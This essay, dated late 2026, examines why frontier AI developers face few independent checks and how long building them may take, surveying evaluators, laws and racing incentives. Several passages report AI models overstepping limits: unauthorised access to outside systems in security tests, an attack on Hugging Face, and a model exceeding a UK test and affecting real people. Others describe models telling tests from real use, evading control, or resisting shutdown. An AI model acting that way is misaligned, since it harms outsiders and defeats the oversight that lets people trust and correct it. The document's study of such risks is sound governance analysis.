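# Why society lacks checks on AGI risk, and how long they may take to build

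## What would count as a check on the development of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies say they want to build it. The closest are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model learns from enormous amounts of data to do many jobs, such as writing, programming or operating a computer, whereas older AI programs each did one. Few companies can afford to compete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

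A check on a company developing AGI is a person or body, independent of the company, that can learn what it is doing and make it stop or change course. The company's own safety team may know everything it is doing, but the team isn't independent if it answers to the chief executive. A newspaper is independent but doesn't qualify either, because it cannot order anyone to switch a model off.

### What AGI and superintelligence mean

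The definition above is one of many. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition, written with international security in mind, that covers systems usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models across ten mental abilities, including reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both are old models. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio sets the bar at the level of a human expert on basically any cognitive task and excludes physical work. *Keep The Future Human*, an online essay critical of the race to AGI, sets the most demanding standard, top-expert ability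 at essentially everything at once, which no single human has ever reached.

Forecasts for AGI vary by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

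Whether AGI is already here also depends on the definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test is generally accepted. The term is confusing partly because it combines breadth and level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates the two: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares only about breadth can say that AGI came years ago. The definition at the top requires both breadth and a high level of ability, and by that definition AGI has not yet arrived, though Brockman would disagree.

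Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. IEEE's *hyper intelligence* entry gives a widely cited definition in almost those terms. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion doesn't specify whose ability must be exceeded, or at which tasks. The second is based on danger instead of intelligence, which may be the better approach. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may come before AGI under any definition, so a check that waits for agreement that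 AGI exists could easily come too late.

### What the checks are for

Loss of control, the least familiar of the harms, is Bengio and colleagues' term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The concern arises because developers train models on examples and feedback, and cannot fully predict what a model will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrongly learned goal might hide what it was doing or resist shutdown. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for this, especially the ability to work independently for long stretches, but the length of task that AI agents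 could handle alone had been doubling about every seven months. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable for any outside body that depends on them.

Catastrophic misuse can happen even when a model obeys its user, if that user wants to do great harm. In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody knows exactly how much practical difficulties, such as obtaining materials, still protect against this. In computer security, the ability to find vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

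The last harm is concentration of power, which could happen even if AGI did exactly what its owners told it to. Bengio imagines companies using AGI to co-opt their governments, governments using it to oppress their people, and one country using it to dominate the rest. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* warns that a few private firms could become more powerful than nation states. These arguments are based on incentives, with little data to support them so far. But they complicate the search for a check, because the government that would restrain a company might also abuse AGI.

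### Five tests

People who write constitutions have long worked on how to check power. James Madison, defending the proposed Constitution of the United States in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". His design gave separate bodies the means and a motive to obstruct one another, so that it would not depend on good rulers. Congress can pass a bill, the president can veto it, two-thirds of each house can override the veto, and the courts can strike down the resulting law. This works only because each body can find out what the others are doing, can understand it, does not owe its position to them, can refuse to go along, and can do so while refusing still makes a difference. These conditions give five tests for a check on an AI company.

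1. Information: can the body find out what the developer is doing, including what the developer would rather not show?
2. Expertise: does it have people who understand what they find?
3. Independence: can it reach a conclusion the developer hates without losing its money, its access or its staff's future jobs?
4. Legal power: can it order the developer to stop or change something, with a court behind the order?
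5. Speed: can it do all of this before the harm happens?

Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. For example, a body with complete information but no legal power can only observe the development of AGI.

The approval process for new medicines in the United States is a fairly strong check. Before a company tests a drug on people, it must send its laboratory and animal data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. To sell the drug, it must hand over its trial results and open its factories to inspectors. The agency employs doctors, chemists and statisticians who can redo the company's analysis. Its independence is more mixed. Ethics rules restrict reviewers' holdings in drug companies, but since 1992 the companies have paid fees that support the reviews. The FDA's legal power is strong, because selling a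 new drug without approval is illegal and the agency can later withdraw an approval. A standard review takes most of a year, which is very slow compared with software development, but the delay hardly affects safety because the drug stays off the market until the agency has finished. A slow review mainly hurts the company and patients who could have used the drug sooner.

The law was weaker in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly objected that the safety data were inadequate, and she still had not approved the drug when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects. She had the expertise and the independence, and the law gave her just enough power to delay approval. But the check was incomplete, because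 the law barely controlled "investigational" drugs. The company had already given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors under that category, and some American children were born with the same defects.

AI has a similar gap. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in products and from the later point when it begins to change society. Unlike a pill in a warehouse, a very capable model might cause harm while running on its developer's own servers, and a check that begins at the product launch would miss that harm.

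### Why law tends to run late

Bodies like the FDA usually get their powers well after the technology has spread. Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and his co-editors devoted a book to it in 2011. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) explains part of this delay in the United States. An agency must put a new rule through layers of required analysis and outside review, and its lawyers draft the rule expecting a lawsuit. By the time the rule takes effect, the conditions it assumed may no longer hold. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu 2026), which covers robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, finds that public institutions are slow to observe a technology's effects, slow to interpret them and slow to respond. These three steps correspond fairly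 well to the tests for information, expertise and legal power.

Faster lawmakers would still face the problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarizes the Collingridge dilemma: governments can intervene early on, when they do not know what the technology will do, but by the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma for AI, in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

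Rules written early do sometimes go wrong. Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote in the 1980s to address a narrow problem. As computers spread, the Act's ban on unauthorised access began to threaten ordinary behaviour, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected a reading that would have covered a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Dickinson accepts the pacing problem but draws the opposite lesson from most people who cite it, arguing that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all. Courts can instead apply existing law on negligence, fraud and product liability to real injuries with known facts.

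A court does quite well on the five tests. It is independent, its orders are binding, and both sides in a lawsuit have reason to find information for it. Its weakness is speed, because it usually acts after someone has been harmed. For a chatbot that defames people, waiting may well be better than passing a hasty statute. But this approach depends on harms that a society can survive and learn from, as it did with the printing press and the elevator, two of Dickinson's historical examples. It offers much less if society doesn't survive the first serious failure.

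### Build time and arrival time

Whether a check is ready when it matters depends on its build time and on AGI's arrival time. Build time is the number of years from a serious decision to create a check until it can constrain a developer in practice. It continues after the signing ceremony, because a new agency still has to hire people, write its rules and probably win its first court case. Arrival time is the number of years from now until AGI exists anywhere, including inside a company that has told no one.

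Suppose a government decides to build a check *s* years from now, the check takes *b* years to build, and AGI arrives in *a* years. The check is ready first only if *s* + *b* < *a*. For example, if the decision comes in two years and building takes eight, AGI has to be more than ten years away. A year's delay in deciding matters as much as an extra year of building. There is a historical record of build times but not of AGI's arrival, and forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of frontier developers in early 2026 expected AGI within one to four years, while the median survey date for the full automation of labour is 2116, about 90 years away.

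In 2024, Bengio responded to people who saw no need to regulate something that might be decades off. He argued that nobody knows when AGI will come, and that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. His argument applies even if AGI is probably distant, as long as nobody can rule out that it will arrive before they are ready. It doesn't settle whether the benefits of acting early outweigh the drawbacks. How much time people think they have also affects what they propose. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

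Earlier technologies often spread slowly enough to give governments time to respond. Industry-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. AI is also too general to fit existing regulators well. The FDA reviews drugs with known uses, but a single AI model may both draft contracts and answer questions about viruses, and no agency focused on one subject covers both.

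Copying makes the timing even harder, because a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. Bengio reasons that a model as good as the best AI researchers would give one company the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of extra researchers who never tire, and that AGI might then lead to superintelligence within months. That last step is conjecture, since research also needs experiments and computing power, which copying a model does not supply. But if he is even roughly right, a regulator that had planned for AGI could face superintelligence within a year of AGI's arrival.

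Aviation became safe partly through crashes, after which investigators found the fault, regulators grounded the fleet and manufacturers fixed it. Some AI errors would not allow this kind of correction. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. Loss of control over an AI system, by definition, means that people have no clear way to regain it.

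Training a leading AI model takes very large amounts of computing power. The specialised chips and data centres that supply it are harder to hide than code, which makes a regulator's job easier. An outside body might therefore be able to measure this computing power before it saw the model. But Sarma and colleagues caution that developers often keep such figures to themselves, and that computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do.

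## Which checks on frontier developers exist in December 2026?

Many people now watch the frontier developers, but few can make a developer stop. The best-informed outsiders are evaluators, mostly from nonprofits, who work inside the companies by invitation. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers in the West, but could not use them until August 2026. In the United States, no federal body has a clear legal power to hold back a dangerous model, and state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information.

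### Inside the companies

Most day-to-day restraint comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. A typical rule requires the company to add certain safeguards before releasing a model if its tests suggest the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The staff who apply these rules know the models better than any outsider, and they can act within hours. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

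But a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds the company changed since its previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be sensible, because a threshold written before anyone has tested the models can easily be wrong, but Anthropic needed no outsider's consent to make them. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

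Insiders also miss problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same 186-page document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months.

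A board of directors can overrule a chief executive, and two of the leading developers have unusual arrangements for this purpose. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so the committee's independence is open to doubt.

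OpenAI's nonprofit board has already tried to use its power once, in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. It had the legal right to do so, but investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, and the trust's founding terms let them elect a majority of the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change those terms without the trustees' consent. Google DeepMind has nothing similar, since it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company.

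Whistleblowers have inside information and expertise, and they can sometimes reach the public faster than any official inquiry, but they may face retaliation. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. California now bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Whistleblowers can also only alert others, who may not have the power to act.

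### External evaluators

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Until recently, evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release, or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo, itself an evaluator, cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before there was a final model to test.

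Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

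Anthropic announced on October 15 that the arrangement had begun. Six METR employees have workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this compromise by arguing that some safety evidence would help malicious people or competitors, so outsiders should examine it privately and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

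Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have more power. In America, they work for government agencies, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and can have the agency order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. The bank cannot ask them to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The METR team moved into Anthropic's office a month after Gyges wrote, which is unlikely to have weakened the ties.

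METR's published reviews are nevertheless blunt. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey. METR considered its sample too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that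 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. The review offers only limited reassurance, because a safety argument based on models' limited capabilities will stop holding as they improve.

METR conducted that review under older and much worse terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but a check should not depend on the company being checked behaving well.

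Two more assessments, made with much deeper access, followed on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. Anthropic made this decision itself, though METR may have influenced it.

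The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

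Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee that scrutinises AI, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on the company, and Anthropic declined. It said that publication might help competitors, but that concern does not really apply to a confidential copy. On December 4, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked again for a copy in confidence by December 11. For now, a few employees of METR, a nonprofit, know more about an issue of national importance than the legislators responsible for it.

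Outside review can help before the reviewers have found anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It was in a set of transcripts that the earlier search had missed.

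OpenAI's programme, which it announced on November 16, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four "embedded assessors", each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control.
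- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

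The rules on publication matter as much as the rules on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

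Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Ordinary pre-release tests are most likely to miss such models, but Transluce cannot publish its results about them. Its complete findings go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

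Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI did this voluntarily and annoyed that it did less than Altman had pledged, and both reactions seem reasonable.

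Even with unlimited access, evaluators would struggle to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly prove false. A financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting standards, but an AI evaluator relies heavily on judgement. The redactions are therefore more damaging, because readers cannot examine the evidence behind that judgement.

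### Courts and insurers

A developer whose product injures someone can face a lawsuit, and parents have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who used their chatbots. Lawsuits usually come too late to prevent the first harm. The threat of a lawsuit also deters the worst harms least, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, however many people it kills.

Insurers could in principle act as private regulators by charging reckless developers higher premiums, but for now many would prefer not to cover AI. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude it from ordinary business policies.

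### The United States government

President Trump, whose administration had mostly left frontier developers alone, signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that asks companies to share new advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls this a fundamental shift. AI companies can legally decline the review, whereas a drug company that skips the FDA's 30-day waiting period before a drug trial breaks the law.

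On September 29, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the companies can inspect a rival's models or order the rival to stop, though they do have a motive to expose its failures.

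A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. It is building a system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Its leaders have told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

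On December 3 the White House published dates for the accord's promises. By December 31, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors also comes a month before the deadline for the standards they would check, which the companies will write themselves.

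No federal body appears to have the legal power to hold back a release simply because a model is dangerous. The June order is only a request, the accord has no penalties, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but does not license them. Still, a company might well delay a release if the government saw the model and objected, because the government buys a lot of software, controls exports of advanced chips, and has many other ways to make business difficult for the company. A legally voluntary arrangement can therefore look rather like an approval process.

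Such an informal veto would be a poor check. It would have no published standard, and officials could use it against a company whose politics they disliked as easily as against one with a dangerous model. It would also depend on what the president wants. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. To stop a company that refused to wait, the government would probably need a new law, or an emergency power that the company could challenge in court.

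### State and European law

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a use that many other rules don't cover. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

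SB 53 imposes fines, but they are small. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law also leaves most of the content of the safety framework to the developer, so a company can largely comply by promising little and doing it. A capable model trained with less computing power could fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

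New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

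Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so. The audits address one weakness of the other two laws, which rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Congress could still override all three laws.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

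The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

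On paper, the Commission comes closest to passing all five tests, but its powers are very new, and a company would surely challenge a serious order in court. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and its work included promoting European AI as well as supervising it. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model from Europe, the developer could keep running it on its own servers in California and using it to build its next model.

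### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute probably has the most expertise of any government body that checks frontier developers. It tests models from the leading developers, but it has no legal right to see them and cannot block a release. In 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with the usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave the company's own analysis in October. The incident showed that a government tester can learn something alarming about a leading model and tell the public. It also showed that testing itself can be dangerous, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was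 then its standard practice.

Since 2023, China has required any company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before the public can use it. Officials can order changes or shut a service down. But the process concentrates on what a chatbot may say. The technical standard for the assessment requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could run a powerful model internally without an assessment. Government guidance discusses loss of control over AI but is not binding. The state controls companies tightly enough that it could quickly extend the requirements to AGI if it chose to, but nobody independent could then check the state.

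### Results of the five tests

The comparison below rates the existing checks on a rough scale of weak, partial and strong. For laws, speed means the ability to act before harm occurs, including harm from models that a company uses only internally.

| Check | Information | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
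| Boards and trusts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong on paper | Strong |
| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| METR at Anthropic | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Courts and liability | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| US federal government | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
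| State laws | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| EU AI Act | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong but untested | Partial |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| China's rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |

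## Why do companies and countries not slow down on their own?

Few outsiders can order a frontier developer to stop, so the developers mostly set their own pace. Since the summer of 2026, several of their leaders have said this pace is too fast, yet the companies have slowed very little. The usual explanation is economic, and it holds even if nobody involved is greedy or foolish.

### Who gains and who pays

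Suppose a developer can release a model six months earlier by skipping some safety work. The company keeps most of the extra profit. If skipping the work leads to a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Pollution is the standard example, because a factory that pays nothing for dirtying a river will dirty it too much. Lawsuits can make the factory pay, but they are a weak deterrent to the largest AI disasters.

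Safety from such disasters is also a public good, meaning it protects people whether or not they helped pay for it. If one developer spends a year making its models safer, its rivals benefit from the lower risk without doing the work, so each company would prefer that others do it. Countries have the same problem. A government has more reason for caution than a company because it has to answer for harm to its own citizens. But it may also fear that a rival will gain a military advantage, and it cannot charge foreigners for the safety its restraint gives them.

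### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both go at the same speed, they split the market and earn 6 each. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. Each company that races also creates a risk of disaster, with expected damage of 3 to A, 3 to B and 50 to everyone else.

The table gives A's result first and then B's, and leaves out the damage to everyone else.

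| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | −2, 7 |
| A races | 7, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B slows, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 0, when they could have had 6 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else loses 100, which neither company counted. If a racing company had to pay for all the damage it risked, neither would race.

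Verification helps by letting each company promise to slow down for as long as the other does. Without that promise, seeing that B has slowed doesn't change A's choice, because A still prefers to race. Suppose the companies choose again every few months, and each will race for good once it catches the other racing. If the chance of another round is always *p*, keeping the promise is worth 6/(1 − *p*) on average. Cheating is worth 7 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it is the better choice only if *p* is below one in seven.

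That is encouraging, but the AI race may have no later rounds. If a few months of secret work could give one company a permanent lead, its rival's threat to start racing again would not deter it. Verification would have to catch cheating before the cheater could pull ahead. Even then, two companies will both race if each expects the other to.

The result also changes if a disaster would badly hurt the company that caused it. Let *c* be the damage each company expects from one racer's risk. The table used a *c* of 3. If its rival slows, A gets 10 − *c* by racing and 6 by slowing, so it slows if *c* is above 4. If its rival races, A gets 6 − 2*c* by racing and 1 − *c* by slowing, so it slows only if *c* is above 5. When *c* is above 5, both companies slow without any agreement. When *c* is between 4 and 5, each slows if it trusts the other to do the same.

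*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person has taken in the stakes, but companies may disagree about what the stakes are. If B's chief executive thinks *c* is 3, B will race regardless, and A will race too unless it thinks *c* is above 5. The least worried company can therefore lead nearly all the others to race.

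### What the companies asked for

The companies describe their situation in much the same way. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers to take part, along with rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

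On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress until no one can understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

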